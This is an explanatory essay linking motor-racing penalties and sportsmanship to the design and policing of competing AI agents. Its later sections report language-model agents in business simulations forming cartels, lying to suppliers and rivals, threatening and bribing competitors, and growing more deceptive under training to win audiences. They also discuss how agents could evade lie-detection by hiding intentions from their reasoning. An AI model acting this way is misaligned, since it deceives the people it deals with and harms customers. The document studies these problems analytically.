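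Fault is harder to judge, partly because researchers have few reliable labels. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026) tested a method for detecting when a Formula 1 car is about to lose grip. To check its warnings, the researchers searched the official messages and lap data from the 2023 race at Monza for incidents. All 14 they found were lap times deleted for breaches of track limits. But Hamilton received a penalty in that race for hitting Piastri, so the search missed at least one collision. A list that contains only track-limits breaches can't be used to train or test a program to judge fault.

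General video models are not yet a proven substitute either, because those that Xu and colleagues tested often classified normal play as fouls. For now, software could help most by searching hundreds of races for contacts, near misses and sudden braking, so that human judges need to watch only those moments.

### What a sound test would need

The agent should race opponents who played no part in training or choosing it. The October 2021 event only partly met this condition because it was a rematch. According to the MIT Technology Review article, Sony also tested its agents against top drivers every week or two before the event and kept adjusting them. That was a sensible way to improve the agent, but it made success against similar drivers weaker evidence of how it would treat unfamiliar opponents. The test should also include ordinary players, whose driving GT Sophy was not prepared for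 when it later raced the public.

The test should also provoke the agent, since a few ordinary races may contain no serious provocation. A scripted rival could brake 0.3 seconds early, change direction under braking, or release the brakes to be ahead at the apex and then slide wide. The game can start many runs from slightly different versions of the same position. Three hundred runs of 30 seconds take two and a half hours on one PlayStation, not counting loading time. Human drivers should face the same situations, because stewards judge an agent's reaction partly by what a good driver could have done.

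Some test races should be close at the end. A driver who is winning easily has little to gain from a foul, so the agent needs rivals of about the same speed, even if they need faster cars to keep up. GT Sophy's 2021 reward included no bonus for finishing position, so the agent had no special reason to take risks on the last lap. An agent rewarded for winning would have such a reason, and its conduct on the first lap might be a poor guide to its conduct on the last.

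Finally, neither the judges nor the rival drivers should know which cars the machine is driving. A judge who expects a machine to be reckless may see a racing incident as a foul, and one who is impressed by it may excuse a foul. In October 2021, GT Sophy's cars had names such as "Sophy Verte", so everyone could tell which they were.

Removing the drivers' names may not be enough to hide which car the machine is driving. The 2021 GT Sophy often put a wheel on the grass in places where few humans would dare to, and it changed its steering only ten times a second, while human players' inputs were much smoother. Judges could instead watch replays from above that show identical cars and only the seconds around each incident. Testers should also ask them which car they think the machine was driving. If the judges are right much more often than chance, they can still recognize the machine, and the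 testers can't rule out that this affected the verdicts.

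## When do penalties make a norm stick?

A test can show that a driver races unfairly, but it gives the driver no reason to stop. Racing officials try to provide that reason with penalties. How well penalties work depends on how much a driver gains from a foul, how often stewards punish it and how much the driver loses when they do.

### Seconds, places and points

Formula 1's stewards choose penalties from a guide that the FIA kept private for about ten years. It covers roughly 100 common infringements and gives a range of penalties for most of them (FIA, 2025). Garry Connelly, who chairs the stewards, compared it to the bands of sentences that judges agree among themselves, as quoted in The Race's *All you need to know about a big F1 penalty guidelines reveal*.

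Most penalties make a driver lose time. A driver with a five- or ten-second penalty waits that long at the next pit stop before the mechanics may touch the car, or officials add the time to the driver's result. A driver given a drive-through must go along the pit lane at its low speed limit, and loses about 20 seconds. A driver given a ten-second stop-and-go loses about 30.

The table gives some recommendations for races from the 2025 edition, printed in Autosport's *The FIA's F1 guidelines for penalties and points in full*.

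| Offence | Recommended penalty | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with no obvious effect on the race | Reprimand, 5 s or 10 s | 0–3 |
| Causing a collision | 10 s, with room to go lower or higher | 3 |
| Causing one with apparent deliberate or reckless intent | Stop-and-go, or more than 30 s | 4 |
| Forcing a driver off the track | 10 s, with room to go lower or higher | 2 |
| Changing direction more than once to defend | 5 s up to a drive-through | 3 |
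| Leaving the track and gaining a lasting advantage | 10 s, with room to go lower or higher | 0 |

Penalty points stay on a driver's licence for 12 months, and a driver who collects 12 in that time misses a race. A driver who gets a fifth reprimand drops ten places on the starting grid if at least four of the five were for driving offences.

Penalty points can make a ban depend on whether stewards judge a collision to be deliberate. When Max Verstappen hit George Russell in Spain in 2025, the stewards gave him a ten-second penalty and three penalty points, which left him one point short of a ban. If they had found the collision deliberate, the recommended fourth point would have triggered the ban.

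In 2026, the FIA told stewards to reserve points for "dangerous, reckless or apparently deliberate" actions that cause a collision, and for other unsportsmanlike behaviour. Valantine, in *FIA tightens Driving Standards Guidelines as penalty points threshold narrowed*, expected fewer points as a result. The change favoured Oliver Bearman, who started the season two points from a ban. Under the old approach, four honest misjudgements in a year could get a driver banned for a race. Stewards now punish ordinary mistakes with time penalties and use points to mark conduct that the FIA wants to stop. But they must judge recklessness or intent more often, which is harder than judging who hit whom.

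### Automatic enforcement online

Online racing has far too many races for human stewards to watch, so software does most of the enforcement. In online races, Gran Turismo slows a penalised car, so the driver loses time immediately. The game also gives each player a sportsmanship rating and uses it to choose their opponents. Rough drivers therefore tend to race each other, which may not deter those who enjoy ramming cars.

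iRacing, a racing simulator for PCs, counts incidents without assigning fault. On paved tracks, leaving the track normally adds one incident point, losing control adds two, and heavy contact with another car adds four to both drivers' totals. A driver who reaches the limit for a race may face disqualification. Over the longer term, a safety rating compares a driver's incidents with the number of corners they have driven, and drivers need a good rating to enter higher classes.

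This resembles GT Sophy's penalty for any contact and has the same flaw, since it penalizes a driver who gets rammed as much as the one who rammed them. Over many races, though, the unfairness partly averages out. Suppose everyone gets hit five times in 50 races, and a rough driver also hits others 20 times. The rough driver then has 25 contacts and a careful driver has five, so the ratings distinguish them without anyone having to judge individual collisions.

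Automatic counting still misses fouls without contact, and it lets a driver who no longer cares about their own rating damage someone else's.

### When a foul pays

Suppose an illegal move gains a driver 4 seconds, and stewards punish it half the time with a 5-second penalty. The penalty averages 2.5 seconds per foul, so the driver still gains 1.5 seconds on average. Fouling stops being an advantage only when the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain.

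| Invented case | Chance of a penalty | Cost when penalised | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 5 s | +1.5 s |
| Better detection | 90% | 5 s | −0.5 s |
| Larger penalty | 50% | 10 s | −1 s |
| Driver only gives back the gain | 50% | 4 s | +2 s |
| Driver gives back the gain and loses 5 s more | 50% | 9 s | −0.5 s |
| 5 s plus a lasting record worth 6 s to the driver | 50% | 11 s | −1.5 s |

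In the starting case, the driver would gain nothing on average from the foul if stewards caught it 80% of the time or if the penalty were 8 seconds. Making a driver give back the gain, for example by returning a place, is a sensible remedy for a mistake. But it can't deter a deliberate foul unless detection is perfect, because the driver keeps the gain whenever stewards don't act and is otherwise no worse off than before the foul.

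Larger penalties may not deter fouls any better, because stewards may hesitate to impose them in doubtful cases. If doubling the penalty to 10 seconds led stewards to punish only a quarter of the fouls, the driver would again gain 1.5 seconds on average. A larger penalty also does more harm when stewards punish the wrong driver.

A lasting record of penalty points mostly deters drivers who are already close to the limit, because their next penalty is much more likely to bring a ban. Suppose each penalty carries three points, a driver starts the year with none, and the fourth penalty brings a ban. If stewards punish each foul with a probability of one half, a driver who commits six fouls has about a 34% chance of a ban, while one who commits only three cannot be banned.

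Drivers also race for places, and a time penalty takes away a place only if another car is close enough to benefit. Suppose the leader is 1 second ahead of the second driver, with the third car 12 seconds further back. The second driver barges past on the last lap and finishes 1 second in front. A five-second penalty, or even a ten-second one, only drops that driver back to second, so the driver loses nothing by trying, however likely the penalty is.

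Sometimes the benefit of an offence goes to a different car. At the 2024 Saudi Arabian Grand Prix, Kevin Magnussen received two ten-second penalties, one for a collision and one for overtaking off the track. His race was ruined, so he held up the cars behind him while his teammate, Nico Hülkenberg, built a large enough gap to make a pit stop and score a point. The penalties did not affect Hülkenberg's result. Later that season, Magnussen reached 12 penalty points and missed a race, so the points on his record hurt him in a way that the time penalties had not.

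### A price or a prohibition?

A driver may foul deliberately, expecting a penalty but judging the foul worth it. Black (2026) calls this a strategic foul in *When a Foul is Not a Foul*. Cheating, by contrast, depends on concealment. The invented 4-second foul falls between the two, because the driver commits it in front of dozens of cameras but hopes that the stewards will not penalize it.

Some racing penalties are treated as a consequence that teams may choose to accept. A Formula 1 team that uses more engine parts than its allowance gets a grid penalty of ten places the first time and five after that. Teams plan for this and often take the penalty at a track where overtaking is easy, and few people would call that unsporting. But hardly anyone thinks a driver may ram a rival as long as they serve the stop-and-go afterwards. Both penalties set the offender back on track, so their form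 doesn't determine whether it is acceptable to break the rule and take the penalty.

Philosophers of sport have debated for decades, mostly using examples from basketball and football, whether players may foul deliberately and accept the penalty. Warren Fraleigh's *Why the Good Foul Is Not Good* (1982) argues that players who enter a contest agree to test each other's skill by the means the rules allow. On this view, someone who trips an opponent to prevent a goal breaks that agreement, even if they accept the penalty. This is true even when everyone expects such fouls, because people can expect behaviour they never agreed to.

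In *The Ethics of Strategic Fouling* (2005), Robert Simon replied to Fraleigh by defending some strategic fouls, on the grounds that some penalties are compensation for a tactical choice. Late in a basketball game, the losing team may foul to stop the clock, which gives the other team free throws. If the free throws fairly compensate the fouled team, the game remains a contest of basketball skill, and the foul may be acceptable. This doesn't excuse every strategic foul, because some penalties are too small to make up for what the other side lost.

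Miroslav Imbrišević objects to describing sporting penalties as compensation, because legal compensation is meant to make up for the victim's full loss and sporting penalties often fail to do that. He prefers to compare them to restitution, a legal remedy in which a wrongdoer gives up what they gained.

Simon's defence is harder to apply to racing. A basketball team that suffers a foul gets free throws, but a driver whom a rival knocks into a wall gets nothing. The rival's ten-second penalty mainly helps drivers less than ten seconds behind. Handing back a place comes closer to restitution, but it works only if both cars are still running.

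Fred D'Agostino argued in *The Ethos of Games* (1981) that every game has an ethos, a set of shared understandings about how players and officials apply its written rules. Basketball's rules, for example, forbid a good deal of contact that players and referees accept. An act can therefore break the rules and still be an acceptable part of the game. *Conventional fouls* (2020) similarly defends a strategic foul when a legitimate agreement or convention in that sport accepts it.

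The ethos explains why a light touch between racing cars often brings no penalty. It is less helpful when competitors disagree about what their ethos contains, as Formula 1 drivers did over queueing in qualifying. An accepted practice may also be bad. By 2025, drivers had all learned to release the brakes and run rivals wide, and several hated it.

*Strategic Fouls* (2017) makes the more modest claim that many such fouls are excusable, even if unjustified, because competition shapes what a player has reason to do. Liam Lawson said much the same about the brake trick when he admitted using it on Alex Albon.

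Fraleigh has the better argument wherever a foul puts someone at risk, because accepting a penalty doesn't entitle a driver to endanger another person. Drivers can fairly choose to take the engine penalty partly because nobody gets hurt, and the 2026 policy on points similarly singles out dangerous and deliberate conduct. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, however, learns to trade off every penalty in its reward function against the reward it can gain by breaking the rule.

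### Agents that learn to punish

GT Sophy's engineers decided which contacts to penalise and subtracted the points themselves. In two DeepMind projects, the agents instead had to learn to punish one another.

In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) put eight agents in a simulated field of coloured berries. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry had caused the loss.

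An agent could also fire a beam at a neighbour, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some runs, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which only the other agents could see, and any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In a third set of runs, another berry was also taboo. The researchers called this a "silly rule" because that berry was harmless.

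The agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first got better at punishing offenders and then began to avoid the forbidden berry. The earlier arithmetic helps explain this order. Eating a 4-point berry stops being worthwhile once the chance of a 35-point punishment exceeds about 11%, but the risk is low until agents can aim the punishing beam.

The silly rule made the agents better at avoiding the poison. It gave them more offenders to practise punishing early in training, and this skill carried over from one taboo to the other. Across 15 populations trained with only the useful taboo, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (correlation −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker, at −0.5. The silly rule also raised the group's total reward, but only in the middle of training. The difference remained statistically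 significant in two of ten periods after correction for multiple tests.

This is good evidence that agents may need to learn how to enforce a norm before it can take hold. But the agents in this setting were not rivals, because berries were plentiful and one agent's meal took nothing from another. The program also identified every offender perfectly and rewarded agents for punishing them. In a race, such a reward would give drivers an incentive to get their rivals penalised, and nobody has a reliable way to identify the guilty car.

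In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), each agent learned to predict what its group would disapprove of, rather than being given a taboo. It learned from a record of every opportunity to punish in the group and whether the agent concerned had taken it. It received a bonus for punishing in line with its prediction and, in the main experiments, a penalty twice as large for punishing against it.

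The experiments used two games about shared resources. In one, agents planted red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster as it became more common. Half the agents got double the reward from red berries, and the other half from green. They all gained if the group settled on a single colour, but each did better by eating while others planted. In the other game, there were two kinds of pollution, and apples grew only if enough agents cleaned up the same kind.

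Over 20 runs of the planting game and 10 of the cleaning game, groups with the new agents coordinated better and earned more on average than groups of ordinary learning agents. They punished about as often in the planting game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from a change in how the agents used punishment.

In the cleaning game, agents that learned only from punishments they had observed directly still beat the ordinary learners, but by less than agents with public information, which had more examples to learn from. Formula 1 publishes its rulings, so drivers can similarly learn from penalties given to others.

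The norms that formed were not always good. Some groups settled on planting blue berries, even though half the agents got more reward per berry from red and the other half from green. Early in training, the agents had happened to plant more blue berries and punish those who didn't, and the prediction system reinforced the habit.

The norm could also fade. When the prediction system kept learning throughout training, earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because once the agents stopped misbehaving, the system had no new examples to learn from and lost the ability to identify what to punish.

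These agents competed for food and sometimes zapped each other to get it, but everyone could earn more if the group cooperated. In a race, though, a driver gains a place only when another loses one.

### Language models with a shared pot

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human norms, so they don't have to discover punishment from scratch in an experiment. Several studies have tested whether they use punishment well.

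In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a 15-round game. The agents could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put in its group's shared pot. The program multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the members, so with all seven in one group, a contributor got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token put in. In the group that allowed sanctions, an agent could also spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

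Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 in an earlier experiment with people. The people had punished 1.66 times for every reward, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens and joined the group with sanctions 28% of the time. A penalty has little effect if offenders can opt out of it. These models are now old, so their scores matter less than the range of behaviour.

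*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a later experiment with a similar game, in which adding punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, the opposite of what would support a norm of contributing.

Too much punishment can also be wasteful. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a review, describes a game in which agents decided how much to give one another. Claude agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher when they were able to punish, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. The review also warns that a model will probably recognise a prompt that mentions a "public goods game" from its training data, so its behaviour may reflect what it has read about such games.

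In all these games, an agent has to give something up to punish an offender, and each agent would prefer that another did it. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, 2025) discusses Robert Axelrod's solution, which is to punish agents that fail to punish offenders. Formula 1 avoids the problem by giving the job to stewards, who aren't in the race.

### Language models as rival firms

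Market experiments are closer to racing because the agents are rivals and an outside authority penalises them. But collusion is the opposite of ramming, since colluding firms compete too little and harm their customers rather than their rivals.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two firms run by language models decide how much of two products to make. Such firms often divide the market, each taking one product. The researchers ran 90 simulations with no rule, 90 with a written ban in the prompt, and 90 with a program that monitored the market and imposed sanctions. The program first issued a warning, then took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm as a last step.

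| Treatment | Simulations with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50% |
| Written ban | 44% |
| Warnings, fines and suspension | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of sanctions with the condition from the racing example: the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size must at least equal the gain from collusion.

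The program acted in 81 of the 90 simulations and issued 427 fines, so the firms did not simply learn the rule and keep to it. The program looked for offences partly by measuring market concentration and specialisation, the same two things the collusion score measured. A firm could therefore have improved its score by learning to stay below the program's thresholds.

The size of the fines probably mattered. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a price-setting game in which a language model acted as warden and set the fines. The fines were generally a few percent of profits and had only a minor effect on collusion. The two experiments also differ in other ways, including the type of market, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of larger fines.

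A penalty can also grow with the offence. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) draws on an economic model in which fixed fines don't change a cartel's price, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra tested such damages on two pricing agents, measuring prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. With the prompt that encouraged the highest prices, the average price was 0.57 without regulation, 0.24 with a warning, and 0.08 with damages. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and their written plans showed no clear sign that they knew about the regulator. The test used one model and seven runs per condition, so the figures are rough.

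Formula 1 already scales some of its penalties. A driver who exceeds the pit lane limit by less than 6 km/h during a race gets five seconds, while one who exceeds it by more than 15 km/h gets a stop-and-go penalty. Officials can scale these penalties because they can measure speed, but they have no such scale for how unfair a block was.

Telling an agent what it did wrong may also help. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied partners rather than rivals. An unexplained penalty did not reliably stop them from breaking a rule together, but naming the violation in a message clearly worked for one model out of three.

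## What carries over to AI agents that compete outside racing?

GT Sophy became much more aggressive when its engineers removed the collision penalties and kept the rewards for progress and passing. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) similarly trained language models to win customers, votes and attention, with no penalty for lying.

### Training models to win an audience

The models wrote sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each message had to draw on a source text, such as a product description. The experiment had four steps:

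1. The model wrote two competing messages from the same source text.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, read both messages, commented on them and chose one.
3. A program trained the model to write more like the message that most of them chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict their comments.
4. The trained model competed against the untrained version on new source texts, and GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harms.

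The table gives the results of the second version for two small open models. A win rate of 50% would be a tie.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen3-8B | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
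| Social media | Qwen3-8B | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception increased in five of the six rows. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The campaign statements also used populist language more often, and the posts more often encouraged unsafe behaviour.

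The trade-off is less clear-cut than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from different training methods. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose from about 23 per thousand to 26. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive but won hardly any more often, while Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation. El and Zou did not train a comparison model towards a different goal, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself, regardless of what it rewarded.

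The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. When human participants compared product pitches by the trained and untrained Llama, they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

The models were instructed to stay truthful, but their training included no incentive to do so. The simulated customers saw the pitches but not the product description, so a model could win a sale with an invented detail and receive no penalty. By contrast, GT Sophy lost points whenever it touched another car.

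### Rival vending machines

El and Zou's competitors never interacted with each other. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test that the company Andon Labs runs, language models operate vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They can email, trade with and pay one another, and each model's score is its final bank balance.

The instructions push the models to be ruthless. Claude World reports that in early 2026 Andon Labs told them to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their balance. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's tests for Anthropic, quotes a later prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

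In the February 2026 games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited three other models into a cartel, a group of sellers that agree on prices. Its members charged $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, later denied it, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock.

Since then, the models' conduct has improved and worsened again. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels and earned less money. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Fable 5, another Anthropic model, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of some related business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices.

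Anthropic's Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the July games. Each paid $1.50 for a bottled drink. According to TechCrunch, quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to a Ukrainian version of the same article (Syzov, 2026).

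Opus 5 behaved worse over the games as a whole. Novak (2026) reports in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* that it first resisted price-fixing as illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but later proposed it. When Sol refused, Opus 5 tried threats and bribes. It also broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

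By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded in the four September games, and that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. But four games is a small sample. If these models formed a cartel in one game out of three, they would still go four games without one about 20% of the time.

All three models lied to suppliers, and Grok 4.7, made by xAI, also lied to its rivals. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Opus 5.5 had no competitors in that run, so the goal of making money was enough to make it start lying.

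Lying did not reliably go with higher earnings either. In the solo version of the test, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and never lied. GPT-6 Sol, which did lie, made $14,428, and Opus 5.5 made $9,235. Because these are different models, we can't tell from the scores how much lying affected any one model's earnings, but a capable model can come first without lying. Similarly, GT Sophy's skill let it race closely without much contact.

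TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the July result does not prove Opus 5 would behave this way in a live business. This caution is fair, especially because Opus 5 had instructions to put profit above all else.

### Loopholes and timid agents

Sony AI found that detailed rules about fault led its agents to find loopholes. Neither El and Zou nor Andon Labs trained a model against a detailed rule, so their work doesn't test whether competing language models would do the same. When Opus 5 fixed prices, it broke a law it could name rather than using a loophole.

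Fable 5's plan for its competitor is a closer example of how a loophole could arise. A seller that controls a rival's supply can influence the rival's prices without any agreement on prices, so a rule that banned only agreements would miss it. But Fable 5 was not responding to such a rule, so its plan is an illustration and not a test.

Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made up the number on purpose. This definition is sensible for someone reading the logs, but as a training penalty it would reward a model for deleting the true price from its notes before quoting a false one, or for leaving its intentions out of its reasoning.

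Penalising every false figure would close that gap, but it might make a commercial agent behave like a timid driver. Suppose that quoting an old price saves an agent an average of $10 per order, and that it misremembers the price one time in 20. If the penalty for each false figure were above $200, the agent would do better never to quote old prices, even when it remembered them correctly.

This too is untested. Andon Labs attributes Opus 4.8's lower earnings to how Anthropic trained it rather than to timidity.

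### Practice against rough opponents

According to the Andon Labs post that Novak quotes, Anthropic had removed training that "focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents". Andon Labs thinks the business training made earlier models better at earning money and contributed to their dishonest dealing. Opus 5 again made more money and could not be tricked into paying scammers, but it lied and formed cartels.

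This gives some support to the lesson that practice opponents shape an agent's conduct, but the effect seems to be the opposite of GT Sophy's. Agents that practised against aggressive drivers learned to keep away from other cars. The penalty for any contact probably explains the difference. A racing agent that fought back would lose points for the collision, whoever started it. But a trading agent that responds to a cheat by lying may get a better price.

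This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Sony AI's experiment, where the researchers changed only the practice opponents. Successive Claude models differ in many ways, and the training Anthropic removed covered business skills as well as adversaries, so the effect of the adversaries alone is unknown.

Colleagues may also influence an agent while it works, without any new training. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 on research in which 94% of AI coding agents broke the rules after seeing a colleague's accepted shortcut, compared with 4% of those that had seen only legitimate work. These agents were not rivals, so the result is weak evidence of how they would treat a rival, but it suggests that an agent can start breaking rules after seeing a single unpunished example.

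### Knowing a rule and relying on it

In Huang and colleagues' simulated races, the attacker got past on average only when both cars "knew" the blocking rule, meaning that the program deducted points for breaking it. A language model can know a rule without being penalized for breaking it. Sol, for instance, argued that Opus 5 should be disqualified for proposing an illegal agreement, but had itself proposed a price floor.

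So knowing a rule was clearly not enough in the Arena. These games did not test whether both sides need to know the rule, because Andon Labs did not give a rule to one competitor and withhold it from another. The racing result may not apply to price-fixing. In racing, the attacker needed to know the blocking rule because it was choosing whether to attempt a pass, but customers benefit from a ban on cartels whether or not they have heard of it.

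The Arena shows that a competitor can be harmed by relying on a rule that nobody enforces. Opus 5 kept to the $2.15 price floor there and lost all its water sales, whereas an attacker that wrongly trusted the defender in the simulated races ended up no worse off.

### Judging after the event

The best-supported lesson from racing is that some judgement has to happen after the event. For example, an email that quotes a soda price of $1.00 looks like ordinary bargaining. To call it a lie, an analyst has to know that the agent was paying $1.35 and had already asked for $1.00 and been refused.

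Software can do part of this work. El and Zou's checker was given the source text, and human evaluators confirmed that its verdicts were accurate. Comparing a pitch with a product description is much easier than deciding who caused a crash. In a vending machine game, though, the relevant facts may be spread over thousands of messages. According to TechFeed, a single solo run contains 3,000 to 6,000.

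The verdict must also have consequences. In July the models could report problems to an address for their "management". According to Syzov, the reply always said that the report had been received and that management might or might not act, but management never acted. After Sol undercut the agreed price and Opus 5 matched it, Sol asked management to fine or disqualify Opus 5. A judge who saw only the second price cut would have punished Opus 5, even though Sol broke the agreement first. Competing agents have a reason to report one another selectively, so the judge needs to see the whole sequence of events.

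### Contact is visible and deceit is not

GT Sophy's engineers could fall back on penalizing any contact because the game detects every contact. Lies produce no similar signal. The supplier that matched the false $1.00 quote had no way of finding out that it was false, and a rival that Opus 4.6 sent to an expensive supplier might have taken the bad advice for an honest mistake.

Andon Labs caught these lies by reading the models' private reasoning and notes, which a real supplier or competitor could not see. Even the operator may have trouble detecting lies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users. The company often could not tell from live monitoring whether a model was being truthful, so it reviewed the logs afterwards.

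A racing agent can escape a contact penalty only by avoiding contact, but an agent in commerce can escape a penalty for detected lies by telling lies that are harder to detect. For anyone designing a reward, this difference between racing and commerce is probably the most important one. Andon Labs subtitled its report on Fable 5 "Misbehaving, with Plausible Deniability".

Racing is also easier to supervise because a single organiser sees every car, writes the rules, appoints the stewards and can stop the race. Companies answer to several regulators and courts, each of which sees only part of what they do. In GT Sophy's 2021 races, all the drivers also had the same kind of car, so a driver who gained a place by shoving could not use a slower car as an excuse. Conditions in the Arena are similarly even, since the machines stand at the same location. In an ordinary market, a large firm can hurt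 a small one by cutting its prices, and it may be hard to tell whether that is predatory or efficient.

### When courtesy is collusion

A driver who leaves a rival racing room protects the rival without harming anyone else, but sellers who go easy on each other may be taking money from their customers.

Suppose three sellers together sell 90 bottles a day and pay $1.50 for each. If all of them keep to an agreed price of $2.15, each sells 30 bottles and makes $19.50. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and takes every sale, it makes $57.60 and the others make nothing. The other sellers see this as a betrayal. But if they respond with further cuts until the price reaches $1.60, customers save $49.50 a day compared with the agreed price.

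Opus 5's 11 broken truces are therefore a poor measure of how badly it behaved. A racing steward might object that Opus 5 kept breaking its promises, but a competition lawyer would object mainly that it made them, because most of the truces ended with Opus 5 undercutting the others, which gave customers a lower price. Both would consider its threats against Sol bad conduct.

An agent trained to be considerate to its rivals could break competition law without dishonest intent. ProMarket notes that, according to the US Department of Justice, exchanging information can be a violation even if it does not lead to explicit price-fixing. A seller that told its competitors what it planned to charge next week might therefore break the law, even though telling rivals the truth sounds like good sportsmanship.

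Some duties to rivals carry over. A seller can compete as hard as it likes on price without lying to competitors or sabotaging their supplies. This is closer to the racing norm than a truce between sellers would be, because the norm doesn't require drivers to stop trying to pass.

### Telling an agent the norm in words

GT Sophy's engineers had to express sportsmanship in numbers. A language model can instead receive a written instruction, such as "be honest with your competitors, but make no agreement with them about prices". This instruction covers cases its author never thought of, without anyone having to invent a measurement for each one.

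An agent may not follow the instruction. El and Zou's models became more deceptive in most cases despite instructions to be truthful, and the written ban in *Institutional AI* barely reduced collusion. Opus 5.5's thirty or so refusals are more encouraging because they show that a model can repeatedly turn down a price agreement, even when its only score is money.

A model's record elsewhere may not predict how it treats competitors. Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit, but Andon Labs then found that it proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. The audit may well have been accurate for the situations it covered. GT Sophy's engineers were similarly surprised when their agents raced skilled human drivers in the private test before the July 2021 event.

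The Arena's instructions make it hard to tell how much the models were ignoring norms and how much they were following orders. "Do whatever it takes" could reasonably suggest that the usual limits don't apply in the game. A useful experiment would run the same line-up of models with that instruction and with one to make as much profit as they could honestly and legally. If lying and price-fixing disappeared under the second instruction, the remedy would be much simpler than anything GT Sophy needed.

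### Is racing too narrow?

The strongest case against generalising from racing starts with the few ways drivers can affect one another. They cannot make offers, threats or promises mid-corner, whereas most of the Arena models' misconduct was in words. Negotiation also has no equivalent of the contact flag that fixed GT Sophy's reward function. Finally, courtesy between sellers can harm people outside the contest.

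GT Sophy's good conduct did not generalise easily even within racing. The engineers needed an extra penalty for one of their three tracks, and ordinary players later did things that the agent had not encountered in training. Harm van Seijen, a researcher at Sony AI, has said that agents still need to "generalize across situations" and adapt as people do, instead of retraining from scratch whenever the environment changes. If an agent has to learn sportsmanship again for a new track, there is little reason to expect the same methods to make trading agents honest.

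In its 2022 account of the project, Sony AI, which developed GT Sophy, argues that respect for "soft" rules will be crucial wherever machines interact with people. Its example is a mobile robot that shares a space with pedestrians, who change direction slightly to let each other pass.

That example is a good one because it keeps most of what made racing manageable. The robot and the people can see each other, a sensor can detect contact, and making way for someone is not unfair to a third person. The risk of timidity would also carry over. A delivery robot with a very large penalty for touching anyone might wait beside a busy doorway until the whole crowd had gone through.
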